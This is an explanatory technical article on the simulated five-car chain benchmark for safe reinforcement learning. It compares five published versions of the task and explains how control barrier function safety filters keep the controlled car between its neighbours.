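# Simulated car-following benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning

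## Why is safe reinforcement learning tested on cars in a lane?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the program must meet while improving its score, such as keeping a robot arm away from people or a car away from other cars. Researchers compare safe reinforcement learning methods on small simulated tasks, and one of the smallest is the five-car chain, a short line of traffic.

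In the five-car chain, simulated cars drive one behind another along a straight single lane. A learning program sets the acceleration of the fourth car, and fixed rules drive the other four. The front car speeds up and slows down as cars do in congestion, and the cars behind it react. The program must use as little fuel or acceleration as it can while keeping the fourth car a minimum distance from the cars directly ahead and behind.

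Cheng, Orosz and colleagues introduced the car-following task in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019). Emam, Notomista and colleagues built a simplified version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021).

### Learning to follow a car

The fourth car is the controlled car, and the program that drives it is the learner. At each time step the learner observes the state, which here means the positions, speeds and accelerations of all five cars. It then picks an action, a single number that sets how hard the controlled car accelerates or brakes. The simulator moves every car forward by a fraction of a second and returns a reward, a number that is higher when the step went well. The rule by which the learner turns states into actions is its policy. A run of many steps from a starting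 arrangement is an episode, after which the cars go back to the start and the learner tries again with a slightly altered policy. Its aim is to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The learner controls its position indirectly. Acceleration changes speed, and speed changes position. Engineers call such a system a double integrator, because adding up acceleration over time gives speed, and adding up speed over time gives position. The controlled car has to protect the gap, the distance in metres between the positions of two successive cars, and a bad action shows up in the gap only after a delay. Suppose the controlled car travels 6 m behind car 3 at the same speed, and the policy accelerates 2 m/s²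 harder than car 3 for two seconds. The gap shrinks to 2 m. The cars haven't touched yet, but the controlled car is now closing at 4 m/s. To avoid contact, it must immediately brake 4 m/s² harder than car 3, with car 5 coming up behind.

A new learner's early policy is close to arbitrary, and it deliberately varies its actions at random because it cannot find a better action without trying it. Without a model of how cars move, it can learn that a manoeuvre ends in a crash only by crashing, or by coming close enough that the reward drops. Cheng and colleagues ran two standard algorithms on the chain of cars with no protection, and almost all trials had collisions, even late in learning. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts the general figure at "millions of unsafe actions" before a policy is any good.

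### Safety during training and safety afterwards

A crash during training does no damage in a simulator, unlike one on a real road. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noted that researchers typically train mostly or entirely in simulation for this reason. They expected a shift towards training in the real world because some things, above all human behaviour, are hard to simulate.

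A method can be judged on whether its finished policy is safe and on whether the learner stayed safe during training. Emam and colleagues sort the literature by this distinction and place their own work among the methods that aim at safe exploration during training. OpenAI announced *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for the same purpose, with the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. The five-car chain is also a simulation, so its collisions hurt nobody, but researchers count them because the same learner would have caused them on hardware.

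*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark studies compare algorithms by the return and the cost of the final policy, where cost is a running count of unsafe events. Two methods can score the same on these measures even if one crashed ten thousand times more often during training. An earlier proposal was to average the cost over the whole of training instead.

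Safe behaviour in one phase, training or deployment, also does not guarantee safe behaviour in the other. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) trained groups of simulated vehicles with three different safety rewards, ten policies for each, and then ran the finished policies without further learning. They collided less than they had in training because they no longer varied their actions at random. But training alone did not carry safety over to new maps, and the researchers added a separate safety check at run time. Collision counts from training therefore partly reflect random exploration, and a finished policy's test results show that it is safe only on the roads where it was tested.

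### Three ways to ask for safety

"Do not hit the other cars" can be expressed mathematically in several ways that are not equivalent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common constraints. For the chain of cars, it is enough to distinguish a penalty in the reward, a limit on expected total cost, and a condition that must hold at every step.

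A penalty is the easiest safety measure to add. Cheng and colleagues subtract points whenever a gap next to the controlled car is 3 m or less, and subtract more as the gap shrinks. There are many variants. The vehicle study of 2026 penalized short time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would collide at their current speeds. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a bonus inside the safe region that gradually becomes a penalty as the policy crosses the boundary.

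With any penalty for danger, a learner will still take risks if the penalty is small enough. For example, if it loses 10 points for a step spent too close to the car ahead but would lose 15 points in fuel by staying clear, it scores higher by tailgating. Increasing the penalty helps up to a point, but a very large one can make the rest of the reward negligible, and the right size depends on the task. The designer also has to anticipate every danger, because the learner loses no points for a hazard missing from the reward.

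A limit on expected total cost takes safety out of the reward. The learner maximises reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c_t\right] \le \xi,$$

where $c_t$ is a cost (say 1 for each step on which a gap is below its minimum, and 0 otherwise), $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for cost, and $\xi$ is the budget. The framework is the constrained Markov decision process, and Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. Wachi and colleagues explain its popularity by its form: the cost adds up exactly as the reward does, so the existing machinery for rewards carries over. Many algorithms in fact turn the limit back into a penalty whose price they adjust as learning goes on.

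The budget limits only the expected cost, so a policy can meet it and still have rare episodes with many violations. With a budget of 0.5 and no discounting, a policy that keeps its distance in 99 episodes and spends 50 steps too close in the hundredth meets the limit exactly. A small budget does limit how often episodes contain violations, because the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.01 thus means that at most one episode in a hundred contains any violation. A budget of zero rules out violations with probability 1, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are almost always zero in the probabilistic sense.

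According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), algorithms built for loose budgets do badly under strict ones, where existing methods either keep violating the constraint or become safe but perform extremely poorly on the task. The paper uses this claim to motivate a new algorithm, so it calls for some caution, but the difficulty is plausible because a learner that has to estimate its cost from samples gets little information once violations are rare.

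A condition at every step drops the averaging. In the notation of Wachi and colleagues the requirement is

$$\mathbb{P}\left[c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\right]=1 \quad \text{for every step } t,$$

with $s_t$ the state and $a_t$ the action. On the chain this means that both gaps stay above the minimum on every step of every episode, including the very first episode, if the condition is to cover training as well. Trial and error cannot deliver that. Something must judge an action before the car carries it out, and for this it needs at least a rough model of how the car will move. Control barrier functions, which come from control theory, are one way to make that judgement. The guarantee then depends on the model. Cheng and colleagues, who let the method learn part of the model from data, accordingly promise safety "with high probability" and not with certainty.

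Their version of the chain combines two of these forms, the penalty below 3 m and a separate condition meant to keep every gap at 2 m or more. The reward of Emam and colleagues has no safety term, so all the safety has to come from the condition. The reward penalizes only control effort, measured as the sum of the squared acceleration command over an episode, so zero acceleration earns the best possible score whatever the neighbouring cars do.

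### What a single lane offers

Cars in a lane are an appealing test largely because their motion is simple to describe. Without steering, each car needs only a position and a speed, so ten numbers describe the motion of all five cars. As long as the cars keep their order, the gap between two of them is one position minus the other, so requiring a gap of at least 2 m is a linear inequality. This suited the 2019 method, which Cheng and colleagues restricted to safety conditions linear in the state. Emam and colleagues call this restriction a drawback because such conditions can describe only obstacles with flat sides, though that hardly matters in a lane.

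The physics is also mostly known. A method that checks actions in advance needs the equations of motion written out, and a general-purpose simulator may not supply them. Emam and colleagues give this as their reason for building their own environment for a wheeled robot instead of using Safety Gym. For a car on a straight road, the double integrator is a fair first approximation, and researchers can add an error of known size to test whether the method still works. For example, Cheng and colleagues added drag to their simulated cars that the controlled car's own model leaves out, along with random noise in the accelerations.

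Failure is also easy to define as a gap below the set minimum, so no human judge has to decide whether a manoeuvre was reckless. The simulation takes little compute, which makes it practical to repeat runs. Repeated runs are needed to tell whether a method is better or just lucky, because results in reinforcement learning depend heavily on the random numbers that a run starts from. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, an unprotected learner sometimes found a controller about as good as the protected learner's, but often it did not. Emam and colleagues average ten runs for each method.

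The task is still not trivial. The controlled car cannot leave the lane, and it drives between cars 3 and 5, so braking to get away from car 3 brings it closer to car 5. The learner does not have room to stay far from every other car, which is the easy way to meet most distance requirements.

### From cruise control to five cars

Control engineers tested safety methods on cars in a lane before reinforcement learning researchers did. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed on an open road and slows the car when it comes up behind a slower one. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada (2014), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, chose it because its aims conflict. Keeping a safe distance is a hard constraint that the controller must never break, so it takes priority over the soft constraint of reaching the desired speed.

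They took the safe distance from the "half the speedometer" rule of thumb, which means staying 50 m back at 100 km/h. This is a time headway of 1.8 s, where time headway is the gap divided by the following car's speed. (Some authors, including He and colleagues, discussed below, use "headway" for the distance itself.) The simulated car weighed 1,650 kg, started 100 m behind a car doing about 50 km/h, and had a target speed of 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. It sped up, then settled to the speed of the car ahead without breaking the headway rule. In a first run, though, it exceeded the limit they had set on braking and acceleration, 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity.

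To fix this, they added a condition that the car always keep enough room to slow down gently. By their printed formula, a car at 24 m/s needs about 61 m, compared with 43 m under the headway rule alone. The car in the second run braked earlier and met every constraint. A rule about the present gap is therefore not enough when the brakes have limits. The example is still used. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) opens its numerical tests with adaptive cruise control and the same 1.8 s headway.

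The line of cars and the concern with fuel came from research on automated trucks. In *Data-based fuel-economy optimization of connected automated trucks in traffic*, He, Ge and Orosz (2018) recorded six people driving one behind another on a road with one lane in each direction. In one mild braking event, the leading car slowed to about 14 m/s and the last to about 9 m/s, because each driver overreacted a little to the one in front. They then simulated an automated truck behind such traffic. When the truck received the speeds of three vehicles ahead by radio, it could respond earlier and more gently, and used 4% to 13% less fuel than the best design that responded only to the vehicle directly in front.

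Gábor Orosz is an author of both the truck study and the 2019 paper, in which Cheng and colleagues name the truck study as the inspiration for their car dynamics and reward. Both papers measure energy use as speed times acceleration, counted only when the vehicle speeds up, though the truck's version also includes resistance. Both the truck and the controlled car drive fourth in line, behind three connected vehicles.

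The changes matter as much. Scripted cars replaced recorded drivers, and a learner replaced a controller with a few adjustable gains. The truck had no vehicle behind it, but Cheng and colleagues also added a fifth car behind the controlled one, so the controlled car has to keep a safe distance in both directions.

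## How does the five-car chain work, and how do its versions differ?

At least five papers from 2019 to 2025 give equations for a five-car chain. All use the same line-up of cars and nearly the same formulas for the scripted drivers. But the cars' speeds differ widely between versions, the scores reward different things, and in one version the learner sets its car's speed instead of its acceleration. Several oddities in the later versions come from the original, by Cheng and colleagues.

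### The equations of 2019

Call the position of car $i$ along the road $s_i$, in metres, and its speed $v_i$, in metres per second. Car 1 leads. Every car moves according to

$$\dot s_i = v_i, \qquad \dot v_i = a_i - 0.1\,v_i,$$

where the dot means rate of change and $a_i$ is the acceleration command, which must lie between −100 and 100 m/s². The term $-0.1\,v_i$ is drag. At 30 m/s it takes 3 m/s off the car's speed every second, so a car has to command 3 m/s² merely to keep going at 30.

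The learner chooses $a_4$. Fixed formulas choose the rest:

$$a_1 = 30 - 10\sin(0.2t)$$

$$a_i = 4\,(30 - v_i) - 20\,B_6(s_{i-1} - s_i) \quad \text{for cars 2 and 3}$$

$$a_5 = 4\,(30 - v_5) - 10\,B_{12}(s_3 - s_5)$$

Here $B_L(x)$ equals $x$ when $x$ is at most $L$ metres, and zero otherwise.

The first term in the formulas for cars 2, 3 and 5 pulls the car towards a desired speed of 30 m/s. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s gets a command of 40 m/s². The second term is the brake, which comes on for cars 2 and 3 when the gap to the car ahead is 6 m or less, and for car 5 when car 3, two places ahead, is 12 m away or less. With the brake off, a car settles at 29.3 m/s, where its command balances the drag. Cheng and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to every car's acceleration, but they do not report its size.

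The controlled car observes all five cars, but the safety method starts with only an approximate model of how they move. This nominal model omits drag and uses gains of 3.5 and 18 instead of the drivers' true gains of 4 and 20. For example, if car 3 is travelling at 30 m/s and is 4 m behind car 2, the nominal model predicts that it will slow at 72 m/s², while the true equations give 83 m/s². Underestimating this braking is dangerous for a car following behind, and the method has to learn the difference from data.

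### What the score charges for

The reward in the 2019 version has a fuel term and a closeness term:

$$r = -\sum_t \Big[\, v_4 \max(a_4, 0) + P(s_3 - s_4) + P(s_4 - s_5) \Big], \qquad P(x) = \begin{cases} 500/|x| & \text{if } x \le 3\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose that in one step the controlled car drives at 30 m/s, commands an acceleration of 5 m/s², and has 2.5 m to the car ahead and plenty of room behind. The fuel penalty is 30 × 5 = 150 points and the closeness penalty is 500 / 2.5 = 200, so the reward for the step is −350.

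The fuel term counts only positive commands, so braking adds no fuel penalty. Holding a steady 30 m/s requires a positive command to offset drag, which loses 30 × 3 = 90 points on every step.

A safety filter enforces a separate hard limit of 2 m by correcting the learner's command before the car carries it out. This limit is not part of the reward. A gap of 2.5 m lowers the reward but does not count as a violation.

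The closeness penalty jumps from zero to 167 points when the gap between cars falls to 3 m, then climbs to 250 at 2 m and 5,000 at 10 cm. Once the cars overlap, the penalty falls as the overlap grows, because the formula divides by the size of the gap and ignores its sign. It is 500 points when two cars overlap by 1 m, but only 5 when a car is 100 m on the wrong side of its neighbour.

The printed equations don't model physical collisions, so cars can drive through each other, and a learner without a filter could exploit this. If the controlled car stops accelerating, car 5 passes through it. The controlled car is penalised heavily for the few steps around contact, then drops back with almost no penalty, because the closeness penalty fades and it uses no fuel. A car that stays in its place in the line keeps losing about 90 points a step, so in a long enough episode, dropping back earns a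 higher total reward under the printed formula. Cheng and colleagues did see cars far out of order. One of their two unprotected learners had minimum gaps so far below zero that its curve does not fit on their graph, but its rewards were also very poor, so it had evidently not learned this strategy.

### Two moving walls

None of the other four cars reacts to car 4, the controlled car, because its position, speed and command do not appear in their formulas. The command of car 1 depends only on time. Cars 2, 3 and 5 each respond to their own speed and to their distance from cars 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

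The starting arrangement and random noise determine how the four scripted cars move throughout an episode, whatever the learner does with car 4. If two runs share the same arrangement and noise but car 4 behaves differently, the scripted cars still get the same commands at the first step and reach the same positions and speeds. They therefore get the same commands at the second step, and so on to the end of the episode. This holds for all five published versions, because in each of them car 5 brakes based on its distance to car 3.

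For the controlled car, the traffic therefore amounts to two moving walls. Under the 2019 limits it has to satisfy

$$s_5 + 2 \;\le\; s_4 \;\le\; s_3 - 2$$

at every moment. If car 5 is 12 m behind car 3, where its brake comes on, the controlled car has 8 m in which to move. If cars 3 and 5 ever came within 4 m of each other, no action by the controlled car could meet both limits.

Car 5 will not slow down for car 4, the controlled car, so car 4 must maintain the rear gap itself. Coasting is enough to cause a crash. If both cars are travelling at 29.3 m/s with 6 m between them, and car 4 commands zero acceleration while car 5 keeps its speed, drag slows car 4 and, by the printed equations, the gap shrinks to 2 m after about 1.7 seconds. Cheng and colleagues report that in most of their trials the controlled car had to accelerate at some point to get away from the driver behind, and that a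 car that cruised until the last moment had to accelerate heavily and lost many points.

One protected learner got high rewards in its first few trials and lower ones later. The paper attributes this to noise, which had slowed car 5 so much in the early trials that doing nothing happened to work. A single episode's score can therefore depend more on the noise in car 5's motion than on the policy.

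Because the traffic does not react to the controlled car, two policies can be tested in exactly the same traffic by using the same noise. This makes for a cleaner comparison than interactive traffic allows. However, a policy can brake abruptly without affecting any car behind, so the chain cannot be used to measure a controller's effect on traffic flow.

### Drivers that brake less as they get closer

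The brake term for cars 2 and 3 is proportional to the gap. A sensible driver brakes harder as the car ahead gets nearer, and this formula does the reverse. Here is the command for a car doing 20 m/s behind another car that is also doing 20 m/s, which works out as 40 − 20 × gap inside the braking zone:

| Gap (m) | Acceleration command (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 6.1 | +40 |
| 5.9 | −78 |
| 4 | −40 |
| 2 | 0 |
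| 1 | +20 |
| 0 | +40 |

At a gap of 1 m, the driver accelerates into the car ahead. A brake term such as 20 × (6 − gap) would have made the driver brake instead.

The consequences follow from a short calculation. Let the car ahead hold a constant speed $V$ and write $x$ for the gap, so that $\dot x = V - v$. Inside the braking zone, and as long as the command stays within ±100, the printed equations give

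$$\ddot x + 4.1\,\dot x - 20\,x = 4.1\,V - 120.$$

The gap can stay constant only at $x^* = (120 - 4.1V)/20$, which is 1.9 m for $V = 20$. To see whether it would stay there, let the gap differ from $x^*$ by a small amount that changes as $e^{\lambda t}$. Then $\lambda$ must satisfy

$$\lambda^2 + 4.1\,\lambda - 20 = 0,$$

with the solutions $\lambda \approx +2.9$ and $\lambda \approx -7.0$. (Without drag the second is −6.9.) The positive solution makes the balance unstable. A deviation from 1.9 m doubles about every quarter of a second. If the gap is a little too wide, the follower brakes too much and drops back. If it is a little too narrow, the follower speeds up and hits the car ahead. A driver who starts 1.5 m behind a car at 20 m/s, at the same speed, reaches it in about two-thirds of a second.

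Once the cars overlap, the gap is negative and the brake term becomes positive, so it pushes the follower forward. In the 2019 formula, this push grows with the overlap until the command reaches its limit of 100 m/s². The later versions switch off the brake term when the cars are far enough apart in either direction.

In ordinary running, though, the scripted cars should rarely get that close, because the brake is strongest at the gap where it switches on. A car that reaches a 6 m gap at 29.3 m/s, behind one doing 20 m/s, brakes at the maximum of 100 m/s² and closes in by only roughly another half metre before the gap widens. Once the gap exceeds 6 m, the brake releases and the car speeds up and closes in again. Behind a slower car, cars 2 and 3 therefore hover at a gap of 6 m while their commands switch between hard acceleration and very hard braking. Car 5 does the same at 12 m behind car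 3. Its brake gain is half as large and its threshold is twice as far away, so the braking at the threshold is just as strong.

The wrong-way slope affects the task without making it unusable. The cars ahead of and behind the controlled car jitter at fixed distances. If a nominal model places car 3 slightly inside the threshold when it is slightly outside, the predicted acceleration for that car is off by more than 100 m/s². A random disturbance or a badly chosen starting position can also put a scripted car on the wrong side of the unstable point. Cars 2 and 3 may then crash into the cars ahead of them without any involvement from the learner.

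### The lead car's formula

Car 1 is meant to imitate congestion, but the printed equations don't produce any. The 2019 paper gives the car's acceleration as $30 - 10\sin(0.2t)$, where 30 is the desired speed, so the units do not match. Taken literally, the equation commands an acceleration of around 30 m/s² against drag equal to a tenth of the speed, and the two balance only at 300 m/s. Starting at 30 m/s, car 1 would pass 100 m/s within four seconds. Car 2 would never have to brake for it, and no congestion would reach the controlled car.

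The expression makes sense as a speed. The lead car then varies between 20 and 40 m/s over a 31-second cycle. The other cars settle at 29.3 m/s, so they bunch up behind it in the slow half of the cycle and fall behind in the fast half. Later papers support this reading. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou, 2023) gives a similar expression as the lead car's velocity. *Stable and Safe Human-aligned Reinforcement Learning through Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a target speed, which the lead car tracks with the same gain of 4 as the other drivers.

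Emam and colleagues have a different version of the problem. They set the lead car's acceleration to $10\sin(0.2t)$, with no drag. Acceleration adds up to speed, and with a 10% disturbance that they apply to the scripted cars the speed comes out as

$$v_1(t) = v_1(0) + 55\,\big(1 - \cos(0.2t)\big).$$

The lead car never drops below its starting speed and peaks at 110 m/s above it. If all five cars start at 30 m/s with enough space between them, none ever has to brake, and the best policy is to do nothing, at a cost of exactly zero. This seems unlikely to be the task used in the experiments, because the safety filter reportedly forced the controlled car to accelerate and brake sharply, although a learner's random actions could also have triggered the filter.

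Both groups published their code, which could settle what the lead car does. An earlier repository of Emam's, *SAC RCBF*, implements the chain in a separate file, `simulated_cars_env.py`. Rebuilding the task from the printed formulas alone could produce a different task.

### The simplification by Emam and colleagues

Emam and colleagues removed drag, so each car is a double integrator. They kept the desired speed at 30 m/s and the braking thresholds at 6 m and 12 m, but they give no values for the gains. Their formula for car 5 also omits the original's factor of one half, which would make car 5 brake twice as hard if the gain is still 20.

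The error in the nominal model is also simpler. Cars 1, 2, 3 and 5 accelerate 10% more than commanded, which the nominal model does not include. The controlled car accelerates exactly as commanded. In the 2019 version, the nominal model was also wrong about the controlled car because it left out drag.

The reward is now only

$$r = -\,a_4^2$$

at each step. This changes what good driving means, in two ways. Braking costs as much as accelerating. And it pays to spread a change of speed over time. Suppose the controlled car has to gain 4 m/s. Commanding 4 m/s² for one second costs 16 in squared acceleration, while commanding 2 m/s² for two seconds costs 8. Under the fuel term of 2019, both would cost about the same at a given speed (leaving drag aside), because halving the command and doubling the time cancel out.

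Without drag, a controlled car that commands zero keeps its speed, so coasting is also no longer dangerous in itself. The car needs to act only when one of its neighbours changes speed.

Emam and colleagues require a distance of 3.5 m from each neighbour, against 2 m in the original. With car 5 at its 12 m threshold, the controlled car's room shrinks from 8 m to 5 m. They write the requirement with squared distances:

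$$h_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|s_i - s_4|^2 - 3.5^2\right) \ge 0 \quad \text{for } i = 3, 5.$$

A squared distance does not show which car is in front. If the controlled car drove through car 3 and ended up 4 m ahead of it, this formula would class the state as safe again. The other versions subtract positions in order, so a car on the wrong side of its neighbour stays in violation for as long as it is there. The difference has no effect as long as the filter prevents the cars from passing through each other, but the squared formula could undercount violations by a learner running without the filter.

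In this version, cars 3 and 5 act as moving walls whose paths are fixed in advance for a given starting arrangement. Finding the commands that keep the controlled car between them with the least control effort is therefore a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, which standard software can solve exactly. The solution would give the best score any policy could reach on that run. Measuring how far a learner falls short of that score would be more informative than measuring its lead over another learner.

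### The Oxford versions

Three later papers, largely from one group at the University of Oxford, cut the desired speed from 30 m/s to 3 m/s and move the braking thresholds slightly, to 6.5 m and 13 m. They also give the controlled car a target distance from car 3.

In the 2023 version by Zhao and colleagues, the learner chooses the car's speed, and the car has that speed at the next step, as though it had no mass. The action therefore appears in the first derivative of the gap, which gives the gap a relative degree of 1. If the learner chose the acceleration instead, the action would appear only in the second derivative, and the relative degree would be 2. A condition on the gap is much easier to enforce at relative degree 1, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they tested only such tasks.

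The reward in this version is higher the closer the chosen speed is to 3 m/s, and the controlled car gets a bonus of 1.5 on each step when the gap to car 3 is between 9 m and 10 m. The reward no longer includes control effort in the earlier sense. Jumping from 3 m/s to a standstill lowers the reward because zero is far from 3, but the abruptness of the change carries no extra penalty.

The lead car's speed, $v_1$, is $3 - 4\sin t$, which ranges from −1 to 7 m/s. The car drives backwards for almost a quarter of each 6.3-second cycle, covering about a metre. The paper also gives its acceleration as $4(3 - v_1)$, which contradicts the stated speed. That formula gives $16\sin t$, but a car with the stated speed accelerates at $-4\cos t$.

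Zhao and colleagues modify the task in their 2024 paper. The learner commands acceleration again, and the relative degree is back to 2. The lead car tracks the oscillating target speed, so by the printed equations its speed ranges from about −0.9 to 6.9 m/s. The reward favours low control effort and adds 2.0 for each step with a gap between 9 m and 10 m. They also drop the nominal model, so a neural ordinary differential equation (a neural network that outputs how fast the state is changing) has to learn the motion of all five cars from data.

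The paper describes the four scripted cars as human drivers who can change their decisions sharply. The cars still follow the same formulas as before, and the sharp changes are the brake switching on and off. The switching is far more drastic at the lower speed. The gain is still 20, the simulation advances in steps of 0.02 seconds, and the paper gives no acceleration limit for these cars. A single step just inside the threshold therefore slows car 2 or car 3 by about 2.8 m/s, which is nearly its entire speed. Car 5 has the full gain of 20 at a threshold of 13 m, and one step takes it from 3 m/s forwards to 2.7 m/s backwards.

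The target distance creates a conflict that neither earlier version had. When car 5 is at its threshold 13 m behind car 3, a controlled car that keeps 9 m to 10 m from car 3 is only 3 m to 4 m ahead of car 5. Whether that is enough depends on the required minimum, which both papers write as $\delta$ without giving a value. If it were 3.5 m, as in Emam's version, half the target range would violate it. To handle this kind of conflict, both papers include a backup controller that takes over when the controlled car gets too close to car 5.

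*Opt-ODENet* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2024 driver formulas but moves the target gap to between 5.5 m and 6.5 m. This puts the controlled car roughly in the middle of the 13 m space, with 6.5 m to 7.5 m behind it, which removes most of the conflict. Strictly speaking, the method is no longer reinforcement learning, because it uses the equations of motion, improves its controller by differentiating through a simulated run, and trains on the distance from a 6 m gap instead of a reward. The paper plots how often the gap is within the target range, so its score does not include control effort. Each run lasts 4 seconds (200 steps), less than two-thirds of the lead car's cycle.

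| | Cheng and colleagues, 2019 | Emam and colleagues, 2021 | Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Miao and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller sets | acceleration | acceleration | speed | acceleration | acceleration |
| Desired speed of scripted cars | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Lead car, as printed | acceleration 30 − 10 sin(0.2t) | acceleration 10 sin(0.2t) | speed 3 − 4 sin t | tracks speed 3 − 4 sin t | tracks speed 3 − 4 sin t |
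| Brake threshold, cars 2 and 3 / car 5 | 6 m / 12 m | 6 m / 12 m | 6.5 m / 13 m | 6.5 m / 13 m | 6.5 m / 13 m |
| Brake gain, cars 2 and 3 / car 5 | 20 / 10 | one symbol for all | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Drag | 0.1 × speed | none | none | none | none |
| Disturbance to scripted cars | random noise | 10% extra acceleration | 10% extra acceleration | 10% extra acceleration | 10% extra acceleration |
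| Score | minus fuel, minus closeness penalty | minus squared acceleration | speed near 3 m/s, plus 1.5 per step on target | low control effort, plus 2.0 per step on target | how often the gap is on target |
| Target gap to car 3 | none | none | 9–10 m | 9–10 m | 5.5–6.5 m |
| Required minimum gap | 2 m | 3.5 m | symbol only | symbol only | symbol only |

### Why scores from different versions do not compare

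In the earlier example, the controlled car is travelling at 30 m/s, 2.5 m behind the car ahead, with a command of 5 m/s². This step scores −350 in the 2019 version and breaks no hard limit. Under Emam's rules, it scores −25 and is a violation. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² instead, the 2019 score improves to −200, because braking uses no fuel, while Emam's stays at −25. The two scores therefore differ both in size and in how they rank the two actions, so no conversion factor can reconcile them.

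The Oxford scores also differ in their best possible value. Rewards in the first two versions cannot exceed zero. In the 2024 version, a controller that stays on target earns 2.0 points per step, at 50 steps a second, minus a penalty for effort, so a good total is positive and grows with the length of the episode. A score of +400 in one paper and −400 in another therefore doesn't show which controller drives better.

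Violation counts are hard to compare across versions, even though every version counts gaps below a minimum. The minimum is 2 m in one paper, 3.5 m in another and unstated in three. The difficulty of staying above it also varies. A car that sets its speed directly can open a gap at once, while a car that sets its acceleration must first shed its closing speed. The other cars also move differently, with a lead car that may be doing 40 m/s in one version and reversing in another. Zero violations in the 2023 task would therefore be no evidence that the same method gets zero in the 2021 task.

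Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable, provided that every method runs in the same environment. Zhao and colleagues (2024), for example, ran the method of Emam and colleagues as a baseline on the modified chain. The resulting ranking applies to that chain, which has low speeds and a bonus for a 9 m to 10 m gap. The ranking could differ on the task Emam's method came from, which had no target distance.

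## How does a safety filter keep the controlled car from hitting its neighbours?

In the methods of Cheng and colleagues and Emam and colleagues, the policy can propose any acceleration. A safety filter uses a model of how the cars move to check whether the proposal meets a safety condition and, if it does not, replaces it with the nearest acceleration that does. The filter works from the first step of training because it depends on the model, not on what the policy has learned.

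### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

The filter needs a measure of how much room is left. For the gap to car 3, with the 2019 minimum of 2 m, the measure is

$$h = s_3 - s_4 - 2,$$

and a similar formula covers the gap to car 5. The safe set contains every state in which both margins are zero or more. It is forward invariant under a given controller if cars that start inside it never leave.

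The simplest rule would forbid the margins from ever shrinking. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, note that such a rule can be too restrictive for a system to complete its task. In a lane, it can even be impossible to obey, because the front and rear gaps add up to the distance between cars 3 and 5. When those cars move closer together, at least one gap has to shrink.

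A control barrier function (CBF) allows the margin to shrink, but only by a fixed fraction per step:

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\eta)\,h_t, \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1.$$

If the minimum gap is 2 m, the current gap is 4 m and η = 0.5, the margin above the minimum is 2 m. The filter requires a margin of at least 1 m at the next step, so the next gap must be at least 3 m. If the gap keeps shrinking as fast as the filter allows, it falls to 2.5 m, then 2.25 m and so on. It approaches 2 m but never crosses it, because half of a positive margin is still positive. A smaller η makes the filter intervene earlier. At η = 0 the margin may not shrink at all, while at η = 1 the filter allows any next gap of at least 2 m, however large the previous gap was.

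The function h is a CBF only if, at every state in the safe set, some action within the car's limits meets the condition. Writing down a margin is much easier than proving that it has this property.

Emam and colleagues use a continuous-time version, $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$, in which the margin may shrink no faster than γ times its current size. With γ = 1 per second, a 4 m margin may shrink at up to 4 m/s, and a 0.5 m margin at up to 0.5 m/s.

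### The smallest correction

At each step the filter solves a quadratic program (QP). Write $u^{RL}$ for the learner's proposal and $a$ for the correction. In the notation used here, the problem of Cheng and colleagues for one gap is

$$\min_{a,\,\epsilon}\; |a| + K\epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat h_{t+1} \ge (1-\eta)\,h_t - \epsilon, \qquad -100 \le u^{RL} + a \le 100,$$

where $\hat h_{t+1}$ is the margin that the model predicts if the car carries out $u^{RL} + a$. The last constraint holds the total command within the car's acceleration limits.

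If the proposal already meets the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest correction that meets the condition. If no permitted acceleration is enough, the slack variable $\epsilon$ lets the filter break the condition by an amount $\epsilon$, with a penalty so large that the filter does this only when it has to. Cheng and colleagues suggest a penalty weight $K$ of around $10^{12}$ and report that the exact value hardly matters as long as it is very large. Their printed problem omits the constraint $\epsilon \geq 0$, which anyone rebuilding the filter has to add. Without it, a negative $\epsilon$ would turn the penalty into a huge reward, and the filter would correct every proposal as hard as it could. Emam and colleagues square both the correction and the slack.

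Solvers handle such problems in real time because the constraints are linear in the action. For the constraints to be linear, the action must enter the equations of motion linearly, as acceleration does for a car. Cheng and colleagues use only linear margins because their condition applies h to the predicted next state, so a curved h would make the constraint nonlinear in the action. Emam and colleagues instead constrain the rate of change of h, which is linear in the action even when h is curved.

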